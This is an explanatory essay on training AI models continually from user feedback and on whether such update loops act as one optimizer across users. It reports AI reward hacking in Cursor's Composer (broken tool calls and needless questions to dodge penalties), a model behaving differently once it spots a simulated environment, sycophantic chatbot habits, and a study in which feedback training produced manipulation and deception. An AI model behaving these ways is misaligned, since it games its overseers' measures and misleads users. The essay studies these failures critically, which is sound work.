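# Continual learning from user interactions as a route to a single optimizer across users

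## What a deployed model learns from its users today

Continual learning means repeatedly updating an AI model from new experience without training it again from scratch. For a chatbot or a coding assistant, much of the available experience comes from its users, who rate its answers, correct them, keep or delete the code it wrote, and come back annoyed when something breaks. Each conversation runs separately, but when a developer uses reactions from millions of them to update one shared model, what one person does can change what a stranger receives later. This raises the AI safety question of whether a product made of separate, temporary conversations could behave like a single optimizer, meaning a process that reliably pushes the world towards a higher score on some measure. The answer depends partly on what companies currently do with their users' conversations.

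### One assistant, two strangers

Suppose that Ana, who maintains a ferry company's booking system, and Ben, a student building his first website, use the same coding assistant. Each opens a session, which is one conversation or task between a user and the model, separate from all others while it runs. The same model answers both. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that were set in training and determine how the model responds. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that the developer can test, release or withdraw. On an ordinary day, Ana and Ben probably get the same checkpoint.

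Researchers also treat the model as a rule called a policy. Given a context x (all the text the model has to go on at that moment) and weights θ, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response y, usually written π(y | x, θ). This notation is useful here because, apart from random sampling, the assistant can answer differently tomorrow only if x or θ has changed.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI starts with a base model pre-trained on very large amounts of text, then trains it further on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores each one, and an update to the weights makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. When the scores come from people's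 judgements, or from a second model that imitates those judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

OpenAI combines several such signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Ana and Ben contribute to the last of these. A thumbs-up, an edit that stays in the code, or an irritated follow-up message becomes a feedback signal once the developer converts it into a training score.

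### Context, memory and weights

Suppose an assistant keeps getting ferry departure times wrong, and Ana tells it that her company stores all times in UTC. It gets them right for the rest of the session because her correction is part of the text it processes before each reply. But its weights have not changed, so if she opens a new session the next morning, with a nearly empty context, it may make the same mistake again.

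Many products partly compensate for this by keeping notes. King, Klyman and colleagues found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered chatbots with personal features that persist across sessions. Such a product might save a line like "stores times in UTC" and insert it into the context of Ana's later sessions. To Ana this looks like learning, and in an everyday sense it is. But Ben's assistant doesn't change, because her notes never enter his context.

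If the developer trains on sessions like Ana's and enough people correct the same kind of error, an update may make the model more inclined to ask about time zones before it writes code. Ben, who has never heard of the ferry company, then sees that habit in his first session. He has no note to delete and no way to trace where the habit came from.

Of these changes, only the one to the shared weights is continual learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) makes the same distinction and notes that a developer can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Products can blur the distinction for users. For instance, a single button for OpenAI's Temporary Chat turns off both the use of memories and the use of the chat as training data, although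 the two mechanisms have little to do with each other.

### How often the weights change

An update loop is the cycle of serving a model, collecting feedback, changing the weights and serving the updated model. Loops differ greatly in speed and can usefully be divided into three groups.

The fastest method updates the weights after each interaction. An article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, a hypothetical assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Ben could then be using a slightly different model at three o'clock than at two, partly because of what Ana did in between. According to the article, this kind of learning is still some way off at scale in frontier models.

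Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can already ship a new checkpoint of its Composer model as often as every five hours, trained on how users responded to the last one.

Periodic release is the slowest schedule, and the familiar one for general chatbots. In May 2025 OpenAI counted five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, since its launch a year earlier, or about one every ten weeks. For each update, staff test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one candidate, run evaluations, try the model by hand and then offer it to a small number of users to compare it with the current version. Feedback can sit in storage for months before it changes the weights, and people have several chances to stop a bad candidate.

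The Oxford article describes the periodic arrangement as one in which users are not talking to a model while it learns. That is true of the copy in training but a little misleading about the product, because Ana and Ben keep using the old checkpoint, and producing feedback on it, while the developer prepares the next one. Under all three update schedules, Ana's behaviour can change the weights of the model Ben later uses. The schedules differ in how long that takes and how much testing the developer can do in the meantime.

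### Whose conversations count

Companies state in published terms what they may train on. The main documents for five large developers are OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying FAQ, Meta's page on training data, and the consumer FAQ from xAI (2025), the maker of Grok.

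| Developer | What may go into training | How a user can refuse | What may still go in after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations and tasks in Codex, its coding tool | A setting or the privacy portal; Temporary Chat | The whole conversation around any response the user rates |
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions on consumer plans, if the user allows it | A privacy setting; Incognito chats | Chats under safety review; conversations the user rates |
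| Google | Gemini activity while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Turning the setting off; temporary chats | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of preceding chats |
| Meta | People's interactions with its AI features | No method on its training-data page | No exceptions on that page |
| xAI | Prompts, searches and Grok's replies | The "Improve the model" switch; Private Chat | Feedback the user chooses to send |

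King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats unless the user objects. "Appear" is justified because Amazon's written policies didn't cover this, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot.

Anthropic was the last of the six to change over. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training on their data. After that date, they would have to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic would keep data for five years if the user agreed and for thirty days otherwise. It described this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in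 to opt-out, since the new terms permit training unless the user disables it.

Users' ability to opt out of training also varies by region. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would begin training on Europeans' public posts and their conversations with its chatbot on 27 May 2025, with a right to opt out. In some regions outside the EU and the UK, xAI offers no opt-out to people who use Grok without logging in.

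Providers mostly don't train on business customers' data. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic left its commercial services out of the 2025 change. If Ana's employer pays for such a plan, her correction about UTC will normally affect only her own sessions, while Ben, on a free account, contributes training data by default. A shared model therefore learns from a skewed sample of its users.

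The last column of the table is more relevant here. Ratings are the most direct feedback signal a chatbot has, and several developers reserve the right to use them even from people who have otherwise opted out. Under OpenAI's terms, a user who has opted out and then clicks thumbs-down may let OpenAI use the entire conversation. Google may collect the preceding day's chats along with the comment.

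A company's statement that it "may use your content to train" covers several quite different uses of a conversation. Meta trains mostly on unlabelled data, so a chat may serve as more text for a model to learn to predict. Google sends a subset of chats to human reviewers, who assess the responses and suggest better ones, so the model learns from the reviewers' preferences, and the user supplies only the conversation. OpenAI has confirmed using feedback from users more directly in at least one case. Its GPT-4o update of April 2025 used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal, which made users' approval part of the score that training optimized.

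### Whether the weights are still frozen

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the models then in use as frozen, meaning that they learned nothing from conversations as they happened and changed only in discrete updates that developers trained and tested separately. The documents that developers published through the summer of 2026 are consistent with that description for general chatbots. None of the five companies' terms describes a chatbot whose weights change during a conversation. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT improves through "further training" on what people say to it, which fits periodic releases. Meta comes closest to suggesting continuous change when it writes of adding data on a "rolling, ongoing basis", but that phrase refers to collecting and integrating data and gives no schedule for changing the model that people use.

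Composer, a commercial product, is a partial exception. Each checkpoint is frozen while it serves users, but perhaps only for five hours at a time, so Composer falls between a frozen model and one that learns continually.

A model's name is a poor guide to whether the model has changed since release. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades the training-data summaries that EU law now requires, lists discrete products such as GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, but one name can cover several versions. GPT-4o went through its five major updates under the same name, and OpenAI admitted afterwards that its release notes lacked enough detail about what had changed. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future, but changes in the underlying data may remain hard to follow. In its later *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*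 (2026), the company states that the types and quantities of data it discloses apply to the model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A later release trained on a new batch of conversations could therefore fall under the existing summary.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European rules require developers to disclose in a summary whether a model's training data includes material from user interactions with their products, including their AI models. The disclosures so far give little detail. The AI Accountability Lab found 80 summaries and judged that another 46 models lacked a required one. It mostly gave the largest American developers a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ or C for usefulness. In a separate assessment of *Claude Opus 5*, the lab noted that Anthropic does not list the services from which it gathered user data. Maynard observes in *What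 the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers must report whether they used a source, but not how much data came from it, and that no outside body checks their answers.

Outsiders can establish that conversations may enter training and that ratings have done so in at least one important case, but not what share of conversations a developer uses, which user reactions currently count as reward, how much those reactions count relative to other signals, or how often the model's weights change between one named version and the next. The strength of any link between users depends on all of these details.

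Ana's session ends when she closes it, and Ben's starts without any record of it. Neither copy of the assistant can make a plan for the other to finish. One session can influence later ones only through a small change to the model's shared weights, which a training process later computes from different users' reactions. This raises the question of whether the system as a whole can still pursue a goal without any memory shared between sessions.

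## How feedback from separate sessions becomes one update

A training program on the developer's servers connects Ana's session to Ben's by adding up numbers computed from both. Published training loops differ in detail but follow roughly the same order. The developer logs sessions, turns users' behaviour into scores, pools the scores, computes a change to the weights, tests the new checkpoint, deploys it and starts logging again.

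### A loop with one simple signal

One example is Cursor's Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Each request gives Cursor a context x (the state of the code), a response y (a suggestion, or nothing) and the user's reaction.

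Cursor converts the reaction into a reward. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training that raises the average reward should therefore produce a model that shows nothing when it has less than a one-in-four chance of being right, although nobody programs that threshold into it. The reward Cursor actually uses also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

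After each update, Cursor deploys the new weights and uses people's reactions to the model's suggestions as data for the next update. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures describe comparable traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

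Other developers have copied the design. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the documentation for the reinforcement-learning software project RLinf, describes a similar loop that ends with an A/B test, in which some users get the old model and others the new one. The new model goes into production only if users accept more of its suggestions than of the old model's.

### Ratings, behaviour and silence

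Users accept or reject every suggestion Tab shows, but they explicitly rate chatbot messages much less often. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart-shaped "Love" reaction on about 0.1% of its messages. These reactions were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly.

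To score the other 99.9% of messages, the Meta team trained a second model to estimate how likely a response was to receive a Love reaction. They trained it on a million examples, raising the share of loved responses among them to 10%. This kind of reward model can score responses that no user has seen, so a small number of clicks can influence training on a very large number of prompts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the Meta model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions each version later received.

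Implicit signals cover many more sessions, but they are harder to interpret. If Ana keeps an edit, the code may be good, or she may not have found the bug yet. If Ben rephrases his question, the first answer probably missed the point, but he may have changed his mind. Leaving is the most ambiguous signal, because Ben may close the window when his website works or when he gives up.

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model can learn from such cues alone. Crowdworkers described abstract shapes to a model with eight billion parameters, which had to select the right ones from a set of ten. Without human ratings, the original version of the same model read the conversations afterwards and judged from the workers' later messages whether each choice had satisfied them. It could recognise "not again" as a complaint even when it played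 the game badly. The researchers left out the last move of each game because no message followed it. After six rounds of playing and retraining, with about 330 games per round, the success rate had risen from 31% to 82%.

That is a large improvement from a small amount of data, but the game was a favourable setting. It had a correct answer, which the worker giving instructions knew, so the worker's satisfaction was good evidence of a correct choice. Satisfaction is weaker evidence when a user asks for medical information or an opinion on a business plan, because the user may not know that a pleasing answer is wrong.

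### Learning from follow-up messages

A developer can learn from a thumbs-down that something went wrong, and from a message like "all our times are in UTC" what it was. Such messages are common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of the messages, users tried a request again and included some feedback on the previous answer, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, these retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages, presumably because people who had what they wanted had left.

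Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often repair an answer once it has the user's complaint in its context. Their method, a form of self-distillation, trains the model to respond as it would have done with the complaint available from the start. It uses the conversation so far (x), the model's response (y) and the user's next message (o). The model first computes a probability for each token of its response, a token being a word or part of a word. It then computes the probabilities of the same tokens again, this time with the user's later message added to the prompt. For the i-th token, the training signal is

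Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎, θ) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎, θ),

where y₍<i₎ stands for the tokens before it. If the later message makes a token more probable, Aᵢ is positive, and the update makes that token more likely in future even when no such message is present. If the message makes it less probable, the update does the opposite.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers yes but adds a few more words, so the user complains. A thumbs-down would count against the whole response, whereas this method can penalise just the extra words. Follow-ups unrelated to the response have little effect. When a user asked for an email to a teammate and then for 27 × 4, the signal was close to zero throughout the email.

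The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. These gave about 50,000 combinations of context, response and follow-up. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on a random sample of conversations also helped, though less, and slightly lowered the score on difficult maths and coding prompts. The gains are modest, but they came from ordinary, unlabelled messages. The conversations were old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so no user reacted to the updated models.

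In a separate experiment, the researchers updated the model after each exchange, with another AI model playing the user. By that user's standards, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time within 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the simulated user's preferences, the model's behaviour reversed too. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

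Reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), developed by Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, has two variants. In the first, the model rewrote its earlier response when a user had asked for a change, and the researchers treated the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected. In the second, used for requests without such feedback, the model wrote 64 candidate responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst using a "persona", a written summary of what that user had seemed to like in earlier conversations. Both variants used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

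In a test on later conversations from 100 WildChat users, another AI model compared each new response with ChatGPT's original one. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites raised that to 52.0%, and training with persona-based rewards raised it to 51.3%. Ten human participants also preferred the trained models to the starting model, in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases respectively. But a generic reward model with no information about individual users reached 47.9% in the automated test. Much of the improvement therefore had little to do with learning what particular users wanted.

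Data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount of data from ten users, which suggests that combining feedback from many people helps for reasons other than volume. Filtering mattered even more. Training on rewrites improved the user-based score by 23.4 points when a reward model removed poor rewrites and low-quality data, but by only 2.5 points without that filter. The model therefore learned from user feedback that another model had selected. Like the WildChat experiment with self-distillation, this one used a fixed dataset. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a live loop but did not run one.

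Training on follow-up messages can also make a model apply one person's preference to everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* by splitting each message into parts before training. A part counts as a correction if every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, and corrections change the model's default behaviour. An optional preference, such as a request for a kitchen analogy, goes to a separate add-on that determines case by case whether to apply it. Unrelated requests have no effect on training. Under these rules, Ana's remark about UTC would be a correction if her code already showed the convention, and a preference otherwise. The model sorts the parts itself, so the separation depends on how accurately it classifies them.

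Lessons from many separate sessions can be trained into one set of weights without anyone assigning a reward. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had models play text versions of two puzzle games, write down general lessons from batches of attempts, and train until they could act on those lessons without having them in context. The improved model then played again and produced new lessons, and its success rate rose over successive rounds. This is weak evidence about chatbots because the feedback came from the games, not from people.

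### One score, summed over users

The pooled objective is the single score, summed over many users' sessions, that an update tries to raise. If r_u(x, y) is the score derived from user u's reaction and w_u is that user's share of the data, it is

J(θ) = Σ_u w_u E[r_u(x, y)].

Here E is an average over user u's contexts and the responses the model gives with weights θ. The shares w_u add up to one.

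To raise J, the training program needs its gradient, written ∇J, which is the direction of change in the weights that increases J fastest. For one context, the expected score is the sum of π(y | x, θ) r_u(x, y) over all possible responses. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities in this sum, and a standard identity says that ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting it gives

∇J(θ) = Σ_u w_u E[r_u(x, y) ∇log π(y | x, θ)].

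This is the policy gradient theorem that Jain gives for Tab, with the average split by user. The term ∇log π(y | x, θ) is the direction that makes the response y more likely. The score determines how far the update moves in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the score is negative. Each session contributes one such vector, and the training program adds them up.

Ana's and Ben's contributions reinforce each other if their reactions favour the same change, and partly cancel if they favour opposite changes. When they conflict, whoever has the larger share of the data has more influence. The program can combine their feedback without identifying either of them.

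Fifty exchanges were enough for self-distillation to reshape a model when a single simulated user supplied all the feedback. In a shared model, the formula would give those exchanges little weight because they would be a tiny fraction of the total. Self-distillation has no explicit score r_u, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, it implicitly raises the unstated reward of the user who wrote the follow-up, so text feedback pools in much the same way as ratings do.

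Real training objectives usually contain other terms. Han and colleagues weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, both based on judgements by trained annotators, and then added Love reactions at 0.1 or 0.3. The derivation also treats each user's mix of contexts as fixed, so it leaves out any effect a response may have on what the user asks for later.

### What pooling can detect

Suppose that a chatbot sometimes ends its answers with an encouraging remark, and that this habit raises the thumbs-up rate from 3.0% to 3.1%. The developer compares a version that has the habit with one that doesn't, using n sessions of each. Chance alone will produce some difference between the two rates. Its typical size, the standard error, is

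√[(0.030 × 0.970 + 0.031 × 0.969) / n].

With 1,000 sessions per version, the standard error is about 0.77 percentage points, so the true difference of 0.1 points is only 0.13 standard errors, far too small to tell apart from noise. With a million sessions per version, the standard error falls to about 0.024 points, and the same difference is 4.1 standard errors, which would very rarely occur by chance.

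On average, one person would give one extra thumbs-up in about a thousand sessions with the habit. No user would notice an effect that small, but a process that pools a million sessions can select for it, even if the developer's staff don't notice it either.

Training also doesn't need two versions. A model's responses vary at random, so some contain the remark and others don't, and the gradient depends on how their scores compare. Common habits are therefore easier to select for than rare ones. If only 1% of a million responses contain the remark, the comparison is between 10,000 sessions and 990,000, and the difference is only about 0.6 standard errors. Getting back to 4.1 standard errors would take roughly 50 million sessions. If the model never makes the remark, users can't reward it.

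Each update follows a noisy estimate of the gradient, whether or not the result is statistically significant. Over many updates the noise tends to average out, while a small but consistent advantage accumulates. Treating sessions as independent is somewhat optimistic, since one enthusiastic person may give hundreds of thumbs-ups.

Meta's experiment came close to this example in practice. Han and colleagues gave real users either a baseline model or one of two models trained to attract Love reactions, with at least a million prompts for each. The more cautious version got 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline, and the more aggressive one got 28% more. At a base rate of about 0.1%, a million prompts would bring in roughly 1,000 reactions, so the 9.7% increase is about 97 extra reactions, or one per 10,000 prompts. On the same assumption of independence, that is a little over two standard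 errors, and the 28% increase is nearly six. Although an effect on ratings can be too small for anyone to notice, users could probably have noticed the change in style behind it, since the researchers describe the trained models as more positive and "bubbly".

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a larger Cursor model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated tasks. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explained that the company had added feedback from real use because a simulated computer can be very realistic, but the person directing the work is much harder to simulate. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one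 and then behaves differently.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records what users do, and Cursor's data pipelines convert those records into rewards. The training program computes an adjustment to all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

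This process repeats about every five hours, mainly to keep the data on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the same model that is being trained. The gradient formula requires this because it averages over responses that the current weights would produce. After an update, the logged responses come from a slightly different policy. Suppose that Composer's explanations are too long and users reward shorter ones. Training on logs from the old checkpoint will keep pushing towards shorter explanations even after the new checkpoint has made them short enough. Jackson and colleagues warn that such stale data make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, they found the signal so noisy that they needed large batches to make progress.

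Training on real users has other drawbacks. In a simulation, Cursor can let the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but the model gets only one attempt at a real request. According to the Sequoia Capital interview, expensive processors also stand idle while Cursor waits for fresh data, and every failed experiment affects a customer. Cassano adds that the method can only improve a model that is already good, since people won't use a bad one long enough to provide feedback.

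For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests in which the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Their article gives no sample sizes or margins of error. These measures may also overlap with the reward signal, which Cassano declined to describe in the interview. If the reward consists largely of surviving edits and satisfied follow-ups, the first two results show that training increased the reward, which is weaker evidence that the model became more useful than gains on independent measures would be.

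Cursor expects the cycle to change as Composer takes on longer jobs. Users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. If the model works in the background for several hours, Cursor will get fewer reactions, but each will concern a finished piece of work. Cassano says the company is shortening the cycle for now and will eventually have to lengthen it.

### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way the designers did not want. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases. Both came from how Cursor treated responses it could not easily score.

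The first involved tool calls, the structured commands with which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a real attempt risked a negative reward, while a broken call carried no penalty. Composer began to produce broken calls on such tasks. The arithmetic of training may be enough to explain this, although Jackson and colleagues write as though the model had worked out the trick and used it deliberately. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when updates repeatedly make failed attempts less likely, other responses become more likely, including broken calls that never received a score. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

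The second hack is harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a clarifying question 0. If Composer has a 40% chance of success on a request, editing scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better even when the request is perfectly clear. Composer increasingly asked questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage it from asking too often. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

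Showing nothing also scores zero in Tab's simplified reward, but there Cursor wants the model to hold back as a result. A missing suggestion affects the programmer very little, whereas a needless question from Composer interrupts the work and has to be answered, and Composer's reward did not adequately account for that disruption.

### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users, because the model can learn to exploit weaknesses anywhere in the system that collects and scores their data. They also argue that it is harder to get away with. Real users want their work done and will object when it isn't, so every attempted hack "becomes a bug report", whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score.

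This argument has some merit. A programmer who keeps getting questions instead of code will probably complain or switch models, and simulated tests do not provide that reaction. But neither of Cursor's examples shows users catching a hack. Cursor says it noticed the fall in editing through monitoring, and the article does not explain how staff discovered the broken tool calls. Staff can also find hacks in simulations. In a later post on Composer 2.5, Cursor describes a simulated task in which the model had to restore a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache from a Python type-checking tool, decoded the file format and recovered part of the deleted code.

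As Jackson and colleagues themselves state, the argument also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. Both hacks arose because it didn't. Users' reactions can't correct a fault in the reward if the scoring system discards them or gives them too little weight.

Hacks that users like are a more serious problem. Han and colleagues found that training too hard for Love reactions could make the chatbot repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". A user who responds to that line with a heart rewards the hack instead of reporting it. In simulations, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* found that training on user feedback could produce manipulation even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to it, so most users would have nothing to report.

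Users are therefore most likely to expose hacks that visibly get in their way. They are much less likely to report a habit that pleases them, or one that changes their behaviour by a tenth of a percentage point. A developer with a million sessions has enough data to find such a habit, but will find it only if its staff have thought to measure it. Cursor caught the needless questions because it was already tracking how often Composer edited code.

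## When a learning loop counts as a single optimizer

Cursor's training cycle raises a score computed from many people's sessions, so in an everyday sense it optimizes that score. AI safety researchers use "optimizer" more carefully but disagree about what it covers. One influential definition is based on what a system computes internally, and another on how it behaves when something disturbs it.

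### Search and robustness

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for better ones.

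By this definition, the program that computes the gradient of the pooled objective J is an optimizer. So is the program that trains any other model, including one that learned from old data and never reached a user. Such a program qualifies because it searches through sets of weights, whether or not anything changes for Ana or Ben as a result. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for what ultimately worries them, a system that consistently pushes towards an unsafe objective.

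Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks at behaviour instead. An optimizing system, in his account, tends to move from any of a broad range of starting states (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². Each step is

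x ← x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

Starting from 1, the estimate moves to 1.004 and then gradually up to about 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 3, the next step gives 2.916, and the estimate moves back towards 1.414. Not every starting number leads there, although Flint writes that any will do. From −3 the program settles on minus the square root of two, and from 100 its steps grow until it fails. Flint does, however, expect every basin of attraction to have a boundary.

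A team of builders with a blueprint also counts, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the team puts it back. Billiard balls in motion do not count, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A tree counts even though it has no separate part that optimizes the rest. Flint therefore recommends asking whether a whole system optimizes, instead of looking for a part to call "the optimizer".

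For a coding assistant, the whole system includes the training servers, the model, the users and the company's staff. If an engineer removes a habit that users reward and later rounds of feedback bring it back, the system is robust in Flint's sense. The system is also easy to retarget, meaning that a tiny intervention can change where it is heading. Under the simplified reward for Cursor's Tab, the model should show a suggestion only if users have at least a 25% chance of accepting it. If Cursor changed the score for a rejection from −0.25 to −0.75, the average reward would become 0.75p − 0.75(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 50%, and this single edit would change what every Tab user sees. Kleine Buening and colleagues retargeted a system on a small scale when they reversed a simulated user's preferences.

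A critical review published with *The ground of optimization* objects that Flint has redescribed attractors, a standard concept in dynamical systems, and that his definition would also cover pandemics and runaway global warming. The reviewer defines an agent as something that both optimizes and learns, so that it can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes in Flint's sense but isn't an agent. An update loop is a reasonable candidate because it can steer behaviour without planning. But it also learns what unfamiliar users reward, so it might count as an agent under the reviewer's definition.

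A definition for pooled learning can borrow from both accounts. A cross-user optimizer is an update loop that reliably pushes a model's shared behaviour, and through it many users' situations, towards a higher score on a pooled objective. "Reliably" requires some of the robustness in Flint's account. People must also be able to identify the objective independently of the outcome. Otherwise, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, even a brick would achieve the goal of doing whatever it does.

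### The loop, the model and the company

Someone who calls a chatbot an optimizer may mean the update loop, the trained model or the company that sets the reward. It helps to distinguish them in cases like Composer's needless questions. The update loop made these questions more common although Cursor wanted fewer of them, and Composer may have asked them without any aim of its own.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the same distinction in general terms in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He separated the development process, the reinforcement-learning system and the agents the system trains, and said each has its own implementation and implicit goals.

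The company is an optimizer by almost any definition, since its staff compare plans and choose those that serve its interests. It affects millions of people, but so do other large companies, such as supermarket chains. Hubinger and colleagues would call the trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searched internally for outputs that meet some objective, which might differ from the training objective. Whether user feedback would produce such a model is a separate question. The update loop is the most distinctive candidate for a single optimizer, because it could push behaviour in a direction that no employee chose and no copy of the model represents as a goal.

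### Four conditions

An update loop counts as one cross-user optimizer only if one user's reactions can change something that also determines what other users receive. In current products, that something is the model's shared weights. If each user had a completely separate model, the developer would be running a separate loop for each user.

The updates must also serve a common score. If a million people could each edit the weights to suit themselves, Ben would get whatever the latest editors preferred, and the changes would have no consistent direction. A common score gives them one even when Ana's and Ben's reactions conflict, because J still ranks one set of weights above another. The score can be implicit, since self-distillation can raise one that nobody has written down.

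The model's outputs must influence the data for later updates. The main WildChat experiments lack this feature because they use fixed logs. If training had given the new model an irritating habit, no user complaints would have entered the data to correct it. Cursor's users, by contrast, respond to each new checkpoint. At a minimum, the model's outputs must determine which responses users react to. They may also change what people later want or ask for, so it matters whether a loop can favour lasting effects on users.

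Finally, selection must be strong enough to change behaviour despite noise and other influences. A toy model shows what this involves. Let h be the log-odds of a habit, which is the logarithm of the number of responses with the habit divided by the number without it. Let h₀ be its value when user feedback plays no part. Suppose that feedback adds s to h at each update t, while the rest of training removes a fraction k of any departure from h₀:

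hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + s − k(hₜ − h₀).

The habit settles at h₀ + s/k. With s = 0.2 and k = 0.1, its log-odds rise by 2, so a habit that appeared in 5% of responses now appears in about 28%. If an engineer then resets the habit to its original level without changing the reward, 65% of the increase returns after ten updates and 88% after twenty. If s is random and averages zero, the habit only fluctuates around h₀.

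These numbers are invented, and the strength of real feedback varies with the level of a habit. But the calculation shows how much the update schedule matters. Twenty updates take about four days on Composer's five-hour cycle and nearly four years at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates. At the slower pace, people have far longer to notice the recovery and change the reward.

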